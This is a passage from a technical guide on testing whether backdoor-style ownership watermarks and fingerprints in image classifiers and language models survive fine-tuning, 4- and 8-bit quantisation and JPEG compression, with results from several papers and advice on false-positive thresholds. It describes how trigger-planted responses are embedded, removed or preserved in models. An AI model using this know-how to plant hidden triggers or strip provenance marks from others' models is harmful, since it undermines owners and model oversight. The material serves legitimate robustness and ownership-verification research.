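Ngo and colleagues also tested copies that had never shared the marked model's weights. They trained new networks from scratch on the labels that the marked model gave to its own training images. Some of these copies picked up the watermark, with a trigger accuracy of 69% for EWE on ResNet-18 and 96.5% for APP on ViT-S, both with house numbers. Further training on the original images didn't raise trigger accuracy in the copies, probably because a network trained from scratch settles in a different basin and has no old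 minimum nearby to return to.

The recovered copies show that a model can fail the check while its weights are still close to a setting that passes it. To use recovery as evidence of copying, an owner would have to retrain unmarked models in the same way and show that they don't recover. The owner should also decide in advance when to check, because checking after each of 30 epochs and reporting the best result gives 30 chances of a false positive. With 40 randomly labelled triggers, keeping the overall false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take 16 matches instead of 13.

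An owner can seldom run this test on a suspect's model, because it requires changing the model's weights. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the suspect's service might let customers fine-tune the model, or that an impartial party could retrain it. But a service that only labels pictures doesn't offer fine-tuning, and its operator has no reason to hand over the model file voluntarily. Even a service that offers fine-tuning may train only a small adapter, and the owner would have to upload the original training images to the service. The experiment also assumed that the suspect had kept the original classes.

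### Training the watermark to withstand small changes

Since owners usually can't restore a watermark, several groups have tried to embed one that lasts. Gan and colleagues designed APP, one of the five schemes in the fine-tuning comparison. If $L_c$ is the error on clean images and $L_w$ the error on triggers, the method minimises

$$L_c(\theta) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon\|\theta\|} L_w(\theta + \delta)$$

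At each training step, the method estimates the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ and corrects the changed model's answers to the trigger inputs. On CIFAR-10, the size of $\delta$ was 2% of the size of the weights.

The first version of APP didn't work. Across six tests that included deliberate removal, trigger accuracy fell by an average of 62.91 percentage points, slightly more than the 59.15 for plain embedding. Networks such as ResNet-18 rescale the values inside each layer using the average and spread of the current batch. APP had computed these from triggers, whereas anyone who fine-tunes the model uses clean images. When Gan and colleagues computed them from clean images instead, the average fall was 10.10 points.

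They then fine-tuned ResNet-18 models marked in several ways for 30 epochs with SGD, starting at a learning rate of 0.05. All the watermarks in this table had a trigger accuracy above 98% before fine-tuning, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Plain embedding | Certified scheme's training | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, text | 56.78% | 26.98% | 96.63% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 28.38% | 0.13% | 66.54% |
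| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 18.82% | 9.51% | 96.15% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), text | 22.18% | 6.35% | 57.56% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), noise | 9.54% | 15.35% | 33.80% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), house numbers | 47.40% | 38.94% | 93.98% |

APP did best in every row. It reduced ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, but by between 1.1 and 3 points on ImageNet. Its lead was less consistent in the comparison by Ngo and colleagues, which used smaller trigger sets and Adam instead of SGD, so the lead may depend on the test.

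Yu and colleagues used a similar idea to mark a finished model without its training data. They cut one busy photograph into many patches, put the trigger on a tenth of them, and fine-tuned the model while allowing for changes of up to 10% in each layer's weights. With this protection, trigger accuracy after the retraining described earlier was 57.52% instead of 19.94% for one pattern, and 24.19% instead of 12.81% for the other. The protection lowered ordinary accuracy by two to three percentage points.

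Their standard of proof is much weaker than these numbers. They compare the suspect's raw class scores with those of an unmarked model, and claim ownership if a t-test gives a p-value below 0.05, which is 500 times more lenient than 1 in 10,000. One fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model had a trigger accuracy of 74.43%, against 0.01% for an unmarked model, yet its p-value was 0.0012, too high to meet the 1 in 10,000 standard. The test also detects any difference in behaviour between two models, and two innocent models with different training may differ too. Counting matches, with a threshold set on several unmarked models, would make better use of the same watermark.

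### Tying the watermark to the task

Jia and colleagues took another approach with EWE, recording which neurons responded to handwritten digits and which responded to digits with a small white square in the corner. The two groups were largely different, as if the network contained one model for the task and a smaller one for the watermark. If a copy is then trained only on the network's answers to ordinary digits, nothing in that training teaches it the watermark.

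To discourage this split, EWE's loss function subtracts a term that grows as the triggers' feature vectors mix with those of ordinary images in their target class:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \kappa \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{mixing}$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between a durable watermark and an accurate model. In copies trained on the marked model's answers, EWE had a trigger accuracy of 65.68% on MNIST, compared with 0.31% for plain embedding. On CIFAR-10 it had only 18.74%, compared with 7.83%, and both results varied by more than 12 points between runs. These figures exclude the share of triggers that an unmarked model would match. Jia and colleagues say that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, but an owner would need several times as many at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

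Unrelated triggers lasted longest under fine-tuning, but mixing features can help a watermark carry over to a copy trained from scratch, probably because the copies start from different weights. Fine-tuning starts from the marked weights, so a trigger response that relies on separate weights can escape much of the change. A copy trained from scratch has to learn the response from the marked model's answers to ordinary images, which it can do only if the watermark affects those answers.

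The evidence for EWE under fine-tuning is therefore weaker. Jia and colleagues adapted a copied model from German to American traffic signs. Training only the final layers left the watermark intact. Training all the layers weakened it as the learning rate rose, although the model lost what it had learned from the German signs before it lost the watermark. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, EWE faded like the other schemes. It also lowered ordinary accuracy to about 82%, compared with 87.86% for an unmarked model, whereas Jia and colleagues had reported an average drop of 0.81 points.

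### What a certificate guarantees

Bansal and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee. They make many copies of the marked model, add random noise to all the weights of each copy, measure the trigger accuracy of every copy, and take the median. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $m(\theta)$ be this median for a model with weights $\theta$, and let $q_p(\theta)$ be the trigger accuracy at the bottom $p$ of the noisy copies. For every change $\delta$ shorter than $\epsilon$,

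$$m(\theta + \delta) \ge q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16. If 84% of the noisy copies of the original model have a trigger accuracy of at least 51%, then any model within a distance of 1 has a median of at least 51%, whatever changed its weights.

That 51% is their result for text triggers on CIFAR-10. They could guarantee 100% at distances up to 0.6, but only 5% at 1.2. More noise extends the range but lowers ordinary accuracy. With $\sigma = 1.2$, they could still guarantee 74% at a distance of 1.2, but ordinary accuracy was 84.18%, compared with 86.00% at $\sigma = 1$ and 89.3% for plain embedding.

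A distance of 1 is very small for a ResNet-18. If all of its roughly 11 million weights changed equally, each would move by 0.0003. At the lower learning rate, clean fine-tuning moved the weights 2.85 in the first epoch, so they left the guaranteed range after about a third of an epoch. At the higher rate, they left it after a twentieth of an epoch.

Fine-tuning can change a model by much more than 1.8 and leave it working well, because the changes are in directions that suit the task. Bansal and colleagues argue that nobody needs a guarantee beyond 1.8, but they base this on a change of that size that reduced ordinary accuracy to 8.4%, which they found by searching for the most harmful direction.

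The guarantee also covers only the median trigger accuracy of the noisy copies, which the owner can't measure without the model file. An owner who queries the model measures its ordinary trigger accuracy, which has no guarantee. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the median was still 100%, but the ordinary trigger accuracy was 9.40%, lower than the 17.20% for plain embedding. The scheme did better than plain embedding on MNIST. In the table from Gan and colleagues, the scheme's training method did worse than plain embedding in five of six rows.

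A median of 100% may not prove that a hidden trace remains. When Bansal and colleagues reset only the last layer and retrained it, the median fell to 0 within a minute, while ordinary trigger accuracy stayed at 100%. The median therefore seems to depend heavily on the last layer. All the text triggers also share one label, and a network full of noise may favour a single class whatever the picture. Bansal and colleagues assume that unmarked models rarely match the triggers, but the certificate doesn't cover that assumption. An owner would have to run the noisy check on unmarked models before relying on it.

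### Class-feature watermarks

Entangled watermarks can still be removed. In *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a deliberate removal attempt cut EWE's trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 99.88% to 8.75%, below the 17.53% of an unmarked model. Xiao and colleagues responded by changing both the triggers and the evidence the owner looks for.

The triggers are unaltered pictures from several classes unrelated to the task, and the owner trains the model to assign them all to a single class. The CIFAR-10 watermark used 250 such pictures. An unmarked model should assign them many different labels, because they have no more in common with each other than with other images. Two extra terms in the training make the triggers' feature vectors resemble those of ordinary images and keep the triggers' vectors close to each other when later training distorts the network.

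The owner checks whether the trigger images still form a group, even if the model no longer gives them the secret label. In one experiment, a removal attempt lowered trigger accuracy from 100% to 19.60%, but the trigger images' feature vectors remained tightly clustered. Reading those vectors requires access to the model's internals. If a service returns only labels, the owner counts the trigger images that receive either the secret label or the one other label they most often receive.

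| Task | Unmarked model | Marked model after the removal attempt | Copies trained on its answers, after the removal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photograph) | 12.00% | 96.67% | 74.67–79.33% |
| CIFAR-20 (20 classes of photograph) | 6.67% | 96.67% | 64.67–70.67% |
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | 11.35% | 95.33% | 73.33–76.67% |
| DBPedia (text) | 15.39% | 94.92% | 80.64–88.72% |
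| Speech Commands (audio) | 8.66% | 95.33% | 79.35–82.12% |

The percentages are the shares of triggers that received either label. The paper's abstract gives 70.15% as the lowest result for copies, but the paper's results include 64.67%. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point except on Imagenette, where it fell by 2.7 points.

These gaps are large, but they aren't false-positive rates. Counting a second label adds matches, particularly if the owner chooses it after seeing the model's answers. Xiao and colleagues say the second label can be predicted from the secret one, so an owner could record it beforehand. Otherwise, the owner should also search for the best second label in every unmarked model and set the threshold from those results. The binomial test doesn't apply because all the triggers share one secret label.

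### Three verdicts

A report on a processed copy can reach one of three verdicts, which need different evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The score reaches a threshold that the tester fixed beforehand for a stated false-positive rate | Queries |
| Not detected at the chosen false-positive rate | The score is below that threshold | Queries |
| Erased | No available check can tell treated marked copies from unmarked copies that had the same treatment | The model files of both |

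Gan and colleagues report that the trigger accuracy of Kallas and Furon's *ROSE* watermark on CIFAR-10 was 97.5% before fine-tuning, 77.5% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001, 42.5% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.02. With 40 triggers, as in the original *ROSE* experiments, these scores correspond to 39, 31, 17 and 4 matches. Detection at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 13 matches, so the watermark is still detected after fine-tuning at 0.01, although more than half its triggers no longer match, but it is not detected after fine-tuning at 0.02. That result doesn't show that the watermark is erased, even though an unmarked model would also score four matches on average.

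A test can fail to detect a surviving watermark because the owner had too few triggers. If a copy still gives the secret label for 20% of triggers, an owner with 40 triggers can expect 8 matches. An unmarked model reaches 8 about 4% of the time, so the test would miss this copy. An owner with 400 triggers could expect 80 matches, which an unmarked model would reach with a probability of about 2 in a billion. A report of "not detected" should therefore give the score and the number of triggers as well as the false-positive rate.

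To support a verdict of "erased", the tester should first compare marked and unmarked copies of the model on a large trigger set. Even with 1,000 triggers, the difference between two trigger accuracies near 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The tester should then check the class probabilities as well as the labels, and whether the triggers' feature vectors still cluster. If fine-tuning replaced the last layer, the tester should also restore the original. Finally, the tester should retrain the marked and unmarked copies on the original clean images and see whether trigger accuracy rises only in the marked ones.

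If the rate of secret answers rises only in the marked copies, the watermark was weakened, not erased. If it doesn't, the watermark may have been either weakened or erased. In the experiments by Ngo and colleagues, text triggers seldom recovered, and retraining did not raise the rate in copies that already gave the secret answer to 69% of their triggers. Any report that a watermark was erased should list the checks used, because a better check could still find it.

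## Testing the watermark after low-bit quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight in a model with the nearest value that a smaller number of bits can store. This changes nearly every weight, usually without any further training. To test whether a watermark survives, the owner quantises a copy of the marked model as a customer might, sends it the triggers, and compares the result with the threshold. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave very differently, so it is worth trying several methods, and simple rounding takes only minutes.

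### Rounding to a grid

A 32-bit weight can take billions of different values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. The simplest method, symmetric uniform quantisation, spaces the allowed values evenly around zero. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, give the gap between neighbouring values as

$$s = \frac{\max|\theta|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where $b$ is the number of bits and $\max|\theta|$ is the size of the largest weight. Each weight moves to the nearest multiple of $s$, so none moves by more than $s/2$. For weights between −1 and 1:

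| Bits | Values available | Gap between values | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.299 at 8 bits and 0.286 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.047 at 8 bits but zero at 4 bits.

These errors add up over a whole network. Suppose a ResNet-18 has 11 million weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and the rounding errors are spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The typical error is then $s/\sqrt{12}$. The total distance between the original and quantised weights, measured as Bansal and colleagues did for fine-tuning, is about 0.75 at 8 bits and 13.7 at 4 bits. In their experiments, ten epochs of fine-tuning at the lower learning rate moved the weights by 8.45.

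4-bit rounding moves a model's weights further than gentle fine-tuning does. But fine-tuning moves the weights together in directions that suit the new data, whereas rounding errors are nearly random and mostly cancel out when a layer adds up thousands of products. It therefore isn't possible to tell from distance alone which is worse for a watermark.

### Why the number of bits isn't enough

Weight-only quantisation stores the weights in few bits but converts them back to floating-point numbers for the calculations. Full-integer quantisation also rounds the activations, the values that pass between layers, so that the whole calculation can use integers. The range of the activations depends on the input. Some tools measure it for each input, while others fix it in advance from sample data. A fixed range could be a particular problem for a watermark. If the sample contains only ordinary images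 and a trigger produces an activation above the fixed range, the quantised model will reduce that activation to the top of the range.

The scale can be set per tensor, with one value of $s$ for a whole layer, or per channel, with a separate value for each of the layer's outputs. Suppose one channel has weights up to 1 and another has weights up to 0.05. With a per-tensor scale at 4 bits, every weight in the second channel rounds to zero because they are all below 0.07. With a per-channel scale, the gap between quantised values in the second channel is 0.007, so no weight moves by more than 0.004. If the response to a trigger depends on that second channel, it could survive 4-bit quantisation with a per-channel scale but disappear with a per-tensor scale.

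Post-training quantisation rounds the values in a finished model. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding while the model continues to train, so that the weights adapt to it. A customer who does this with clean data is fine-tuning and quantising the model at once, and a test of rounding alone doesn't cover that case.

### How large a change is needed to alter a response

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest. The lead of the winning class over the runner-up is the margin, $\gamma$. For a working trigger, the winning class is the secret label. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that a change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, can alter the answer only if

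$$\|\Delta\theta\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $L$ is a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights move. A trigger with a large margin can withstand a larger change.

Evans and Tanner work through an example with one image and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The margin was 2.55 and $L$ was about 564, so no change to the weights smaller than 0.0032 could alter the model's answer. They then pruned the network by setting its smallest weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, which is within the guarantee. The answer changed when the distance reached 0.0914, nearly 30 times the guaranteed minimum. They had trained this model to change its answers under pruning, so an ordinary model might have withstood more.

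The guarantee can't certify that a watermark survives quantisation. In the ResNet-18 example above, even 8-bit rounding moves the weights by 0.75, more than 200 times the distance the guarantee covers. The watermark may still survive, because the formula is for the worst case, where the whole change points in the most harmful direction, and rounding errors don't all point that way.

A rougher estimate is more useful here. If the rounding errors are independent of one another and of the direction that hurts the trigger most, the margin shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most

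$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{12}}$$

With the same $L$ and weights between −0.1 and 0.1, this is 0.18 at 8 bits and 3.3 at 4 bits. A trigger with a margin of 2.55 should be safe at 8 bits but could easily fail at 4 bits. The estimate also assumes that scores change in proportion to the weights, which is doubtful for changes as large as those at 4 bits. Still, the estimate helps explain why 8-bit quantisation usually has little effect and why 4-bit results vary so much.

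Some layers are more sensitive to changes than others. Evans and Tanner also derive an exact formula for the smallest change to a single layer that alters an answer. In a five-layer network, it was 0.421 for the first layer and 0.105 for the last. They found that the later layers of Phi-2, a language model, were more sensitive too. A test report should therefore list any layers that the quantisation tool left at full precision.

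The owner has the marked model, so they can measure each trigger's margin before release. Triggers with small margins are likely to fail first, and the owner can train on them for longer or replace them.

### Measurements at 8 and 4 bits

Evans and Tanner also measured how well an ordinary backdoor survives quantisation. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, and every image containing it had the same target label. The figures are averages of five runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

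| Dataset and network | Task accuracy at 32, 8 and 4 bits | Trigger accuracy at 32, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 82.67%, 82.61%, 76.63% | 94.94%, 94.77%, 78.49% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.60%, 92.62%, 85.67% | 94.02%, 93.85%, 83.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.25%, 93.25%, 90.94% | 98.32%, 99.95%, 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 85.56%, 85.55%, 83.35% | 96.82%, 96.79%, 97.20% |
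| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 39.75%, 39.70%, 33.98% | 98.12%, 98.09%, 94.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 40.11%, 39.97%, 12.16% | 98.68%, 99.07%, 97.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 56.80%, 56.75%, 53.11% | 99.35%, 99.44%, 99.47% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 41.32%, 41.26%, 38.68% | 98.74%, 98.72%, 99.76% |

Quantising to 8 bits reduced neither task accuracy nor trigger accuracy. At 4 bits, trigger accuracy fell by 16 points for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and by 11 for MobileNetV2, but by less than 4 points in every other case. Task accuracy fell in all eight cases.

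A typical watermark would probably survive quantisation less well than this one did. The training loss included the model's errors at 8 and 4 bits as well as at full precision, so the weights had already adapted to the quantisation grid. The white square also appeared in a fifth of the training images, whereas an owner with 40 triggers might relabel one image in a thousand.

Pandey and Ye quantised their models only after training. They used a ResNet-18 with a similar white square on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

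| Dataset | Task accuracy at 32, 8 and 4 bits | Trigger accuracy at 32, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8%, 90.8%, 52.7% | 99.8%, 99.8%, 91.0% |
| GTSRB | 96.0%, 96.0%, 95.6% | 99.4%, 99.4%, 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the 4-bit copy gave the planted response 91% of the time but got nearly half of the ordinary images wrong. No customer would use such a copy, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that the watermark survives in practice. The GTSRB result is better evidence because that model still worked.

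The 8-bit test may have been milder than it looks. Pandey and Ye used a PyTorch function that by default quantises fully connected layers but not convolutional ones. A standard ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, so most of the network may have stayed at full precision. That would explain why the 8-bit figures match the 32-bit ones to the last digit.

At 4 bits, ResNet-18's task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.94% in Evans and Tanner's study but 52.7% in Pandey and Ye's. The most likely reason is that Evans and Tanner accounted for quantisation during training. A difference in scales may also have contributed. Pandey and Ye used per-channel scales, but Evans and Tanner describe theirs as per-layer in one appendix and per-channel in another.

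*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in a vision-language model where a planted response survived quantisation to 4 bits but not to 8. So keeping more bits doesn't always make a planted response more likely to survive.

### Watermarks in image classifiers

*DeepTracer* tested its watermark over the widest range of bit widths. The models in the table are copies trained on the marked model's answers and then quantised. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures in 10 classes.

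| Bits | Fashion-MNIST, task and triggers | CIFAR-10, task and triggers | CIFAR-100, task and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.23% and 100% | 75.67% and 98.75% | 30.82% and 100% |
| 8 | 87.39% and 100% | 75.80% and 98.60% | 31.11% and 100% |
| 6 | 86.59% and 100% | 75.25% and 98.70% | 30.83% and 100% |
| 4 | 53.78% and 98.70% | 70.35% and 99.40% | 24.15% and 100% |
| 3 | 10.00% and 0% | 11.99% and 37.55% | 1.44% and 29.20% |
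| 2 | 10.00% and 0% | 10.00% and 0% | 1.00% and 0% |

The watermark survived at every bit width that left the copy usable. At 4 bits, the copies lost between 5 and 33 points of task accuracy but still responded to almost all of their triggers.

At 3 bits, the copies were barely better than guessing, yet two of the three still passed *DeepTracer*'s threshold of 20% trigger accuracy. These passes, including the one at 37.55%, don't show that the watermark survived, because all the triggers share one label and a badly damaged classifier often gives most pictures the same few labels. At 2 bits, task accuracy was exactly 10% or 1%, which is what a model would score if it gave every picture the same label. Such a model would have a trigger accuracy of 100% if that label was the secret one and 0% otherwise, so the 0% at 2 bits doesn't show that quantisation erased the watermark.

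Unmarked models at full precision scored 0%, which suggests that 20% is a safe threshold for intact models. The score is exactly 0% partly because the owner discards any trigger to which an unmarked model gives the secret label, but it was only 0.07% before this step. A threshold chosen for intact models may not suit damaged ones, so the owner would also have to test unmarked models quantised to 3 bits.

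*T2S* used a ResNet-18 with 500 triggers per dataset. Quantising the marked model itself to 4 bits left trigger accuracy at 100% but reduced task accuracy by more than 5%. In copies trained on the marked model's answers, trigger accuracy stayed above 95% at 4 bits on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although task accuracy began to fall sharply. At 8 bits, neither accuracy changed much. On average, unmarked models gave the secret label for 0.32% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% on CIFAR-100.

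Other ways of shrinking a model can damage the watermark more than quantisation does. In the *T2S* experiment, a smaller network trained on both the marked model's answers and the true labels had a trigger accuracy of 73.87% on CIFAR-10 and 80.67% on CIFAR-100, while its task accuracy stayed high. A watermark that survives 4-bit rounding may therefore not survive other kinds of compression.

In both papers, the triggers still worked after quantisation had reduced the network's accuracy on its main task. Evans and Tanner suggest that a white square is so easy to learn that a network responds to it even with coarse weights. Telling a cat from a dog depends on finer distinctions, which rounding can blur. This explanation may not apply to 40 photographs with random labels, because the network has to memorise each one separately and may do so with a small margin.

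### Language models marked with trigger phrases

Companies often fine-tune and quantise a language model before using it. Researchers usually call a mark planted in a language model a fingerprint, but it works like a backdoor watermark. The trigger is a phrase, a question or a conversation, and the expected answer is a particular word, sentence or style of writing.

An early example concerns fine-tuning alone. In *Watermarking PLMs on Classification Tasks by Combining Contrastive Learning with Weight Perturbation*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) marked BERT and similar models, which customers fine-tune to classify text. They used a rare word such as "cf" as the trigger and trained each model to give sentences containing it similar vectors, far from those of other sentences. The owner doesn't know which classes a customer will use, but expects sentences with the trigger to fall into the same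 class. To check a model, the owner sends it sentences with and without the trigger and runs a statistical test for a difference in the labels.

After fine-tuning on film reviews and news articles, the marked models had ownership scores between 93% and 100%. Unmarked models scored almost zero on the two film-review tasks, but on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, their average scores ranged from 32% to 54%. A threshold set on film reviews could therefore be much too low for models that classify news.

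For quantisation, *CTCC* (2025) compares four methods on two models with 7 billion weights each. Its own method uses a contradiction between two messages in a conversation as the trigger, such as a user saying they dislike drinking water and later reporting that they drank three bottles of it. Instructional Fingerprinting uses rare words as triggers, and HashChain plants answers to 10 natural-looking questions. ProFlingo searches for prompts that already make the finished model respond unusually, without planting anything in it.

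| Method | LLaMA-2, triggers that worked at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Mistral, triggers that worked at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| HashChain | 90%, 100%, 90% | 90%, 90%, 90% |
| *CTCC* | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| ProFlingo | 100%, 100%, 90% | 92.30%, 92.30%, 73.07% |

Quantisation did not harm the three planted marks. HashChain's rise from 90% to 100% at 8 bits reflects one question out of 10. ProFlingo lost more because its prompts depend on fine details of the original weights. But a mark that survives quantisation may not survive fine-tuning. *CTCC* reports that HashChain weakens sharply when someone fine-tunes the model or merges it with another.

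The *CTCC* paper defines a false-activation rate, but for ordinary conversations with the marked model, not for unmarked models.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its mark still worked after quantisation and, in separate tests, that most models kept it after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. The number of triggers may also affect the result. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies of survival after fine-tuning planted only a few triggers, and investigates the effect of planting more. An owner who plants many triggers can run a stronger statistical test, but only if the triggers survive.

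#### A test with a stated false-positive rate

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, give a false-positive rate for the whole model. They fine-tune a language model so that its answers on one subject, either mathematics or medicine, end with sentences that have a secret semantic structure. This structure is a fixed pattern of relations between ideas, such as a calculation and its result, and the wording and grammar can vary. Any question on the subject acts as a trigger. The owner asks 100 new questions, and an automated checker counts the answers that have the structure.

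Unmarked models sometimes use the same structure by chance. From tests on such models, they estimate that this happens in at most 2.95% of answers. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, they then set the threshold with Hoeffding's inequality:

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5$$

They round this up to 22 and require more than 22 matches. If the answers are independent, an exact binomial calculation gives a threshold of only 10 matches for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, or 12 for 1 in 10,000. The higher threshold is useful because unmarked models differ in how often they use the structure. Even one that used it in 10% of its answers would reach 23 matches only about once in 9,000 checks.

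The mark passed in all 57 combinations of three models and 19 conditions, including fine-tuning and quantisation to 8 and 4 bits with the popular bitsandbytes library. No unmarked model passed. Because the combinations share three models, they are weaker evidence than 57 separately marked models would be. Each condition applied only one change, so the results don't cover a copy that a customer has both fine-tuned and quantised.

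Sun and colleagues compared their method with five others, each under its own rule for claiming ownership. Instructional Fingerprinting, for example, counts a model as marked if any one of eight queries works. A pass under that rule and a pass with 23 matches out of 100 may have very different false-positive rates. One of the other methods failed on Llama at some decoding settings even with unaltered weights, so a tester should keep those settings the same before and after quantisation.

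#### Three 4-bit methods

*Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) compares three common 4-bit quantisation methods on small language models. GPTQ rounds the weights to keep each layer's output on sample text as accurate as possible. AWQ reduces the rounding error for the weights that matter most on sample text. Q4_K_M rounds the weights in small blocks, each with its own scale.

The study is about private data, but a watermark's planted answer to a trigger phrase is also a memorised string. It fine-tuned models on secret strings, quantised them and then tried to extract the strings. GPTQ kept the changes from fine-tuning almost intact, yet none of the 100 strings could be extracted afterwards. Within the strings, AWQ changed the model's predicted next token (a word or part of a word) at 78% of positions, compared with 48% for Q4_K_M. In ordinary text, where the model was almost certain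 of the next token, the figures were 0% for AWQ and 0.3% for Q4_K_M.

This fits the theory of margins, since the same rounding error matters much more where the model is less certain. The study also suggests that GPTQ corrects its errors poorly for rare words that hardly appear in the sample text. This is a particular risk for watermarks because many owners choose rare words as triggers so that customers are unlikely to type them.

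Longer expected answers are also less likely to survive intact. If each token has a 52% chance of surviving and the owner requires all 10 tokens of an answer, the answer survives about once in 700 attempts. An owner who counted the tokens separately would still find about five in place. Short answers or partial credit should therefore make a check more durable, but the owner would have to measure how often unmarked models pass the same check.

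### A test procedure

The tester should first record exactly how they quantised the model, because "4-bit" alone is too little information for anyone to repeat the test. A useful record might read: "GPTQ, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations, one scale per 128 weights, output layer at 16 bits, 128 passages of web text as sample data." The tester should choose methods that customers use and include at least one 8-bit and one 4-bit version. For bitsandbytes, they should run both, because its usual 8-bit mode rounds weights and most activations, while its 4-bit mode rounds only weights.

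Next, the tester should decide how large a loss of task accuracy a customer would accept, and then measure the loss. A limit of five points would exclude the 4-bit CIFAR-10 copy that scored 52.7%, regardless of how it responded to the triggers. The report should still include such copies, but as too damaged to count for or against the watermark.

The tester should use the same triggers before and after quantisation and record which ones changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 triggers, 20 stop working and five start. Trigger accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, but if gains and losses were equally likely, at least 20 of the 25 changes would be losses only about once in 500 tests. The watermark is therefore probably a little weaker, though still easy to detect.

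The tester should also check the false-positive rate after quantisation. With random labels, the binomial threshold still holds, because an unmarked model's predictions remain independent of those labels after rounding. With a shared label, rounding may push unmarked models towards that label, so the tester has to quantise a panel of them in the same way and run the full check on each. If the check uses vector scores, the tester should score the clean images again, because the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change.

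Finally, the tester should combine quantisation with fine-tuning. A watermark may pass each test separately but fail the combination, because fine-tuning can shrink a trigger's margin without changing the answer. In the earlier estimate, 8-bit rounding shifted margins by about 0.18. This would hardly affect a trigger with a margin of 2.55, but if fine-tuning had reduced the margin to 0.2, rounding would break the trigger about 13% of the time. Similarly, a copy with 17 matches out of 40 after fine-tuning passes the 13-match rule, but fails if it then loses five of those matches to quantisation.

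The combined test should follow the customer's order, which is usually to fine-tune first and quantise afterwards. Some customers instead quantise the model and then train a LoRA adapter on top, and this needs its own test. Each marked model and its unmarked partner should go through the following versions:

| Weights | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Baseline | Effect of fine-tuning alone |
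| 8 bits | Effect of 8-bit rounding alone | Combined effect at 8 bits |
| 4 bits | Effect of 4-bit rounding alone | Combined effect at 4 bits |

Filling in the table requires little beyond the fine-tuning test, because the tester can quantise the copies already fine-tuned for that test. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so repeating it on one model adds no information. Repeat runs should use models newly watermarked with different triggers and, for methods such as GPTQ, different sample text.

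## Testing with JPEG-compressed and cropped query images

Many online services compress or crop uploaded images before the model receives them. This can change a trigger image enough that the marked model gives an ordinary answer, even though the watermark is intact. To measure this effect, the tester compresses or crops the trigger images at several strengths, sends them to the marked model, and counts how many still produce the secret response.

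### How JPEG changes an image

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less exactly than broad areas of light and dark. *ComMark*, which uses the same process to make its triggers, describes the main steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. The eye is less sensitive to colour, so JPEG stores it more coarsely.
2. Divide the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
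3. Describe each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient.
4. Divide each coefficient by a number from a table, the step size, and round the result to the nearest whole number.
5. To display the picture, multiply the whole numbers by their step sizes and add the patterns together again.

Most of the loss in JPEG compression comes from dividing each coefficient by a step size and rounding the result. With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 6 becomes 0.375, which rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears from the block. A coefficient of 44 becomes 2.75, which rounds to 3 and is decoded as 48.

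The quality setting $Q$ multiplies every step size in the standard table, $q_{\text{std}}$:

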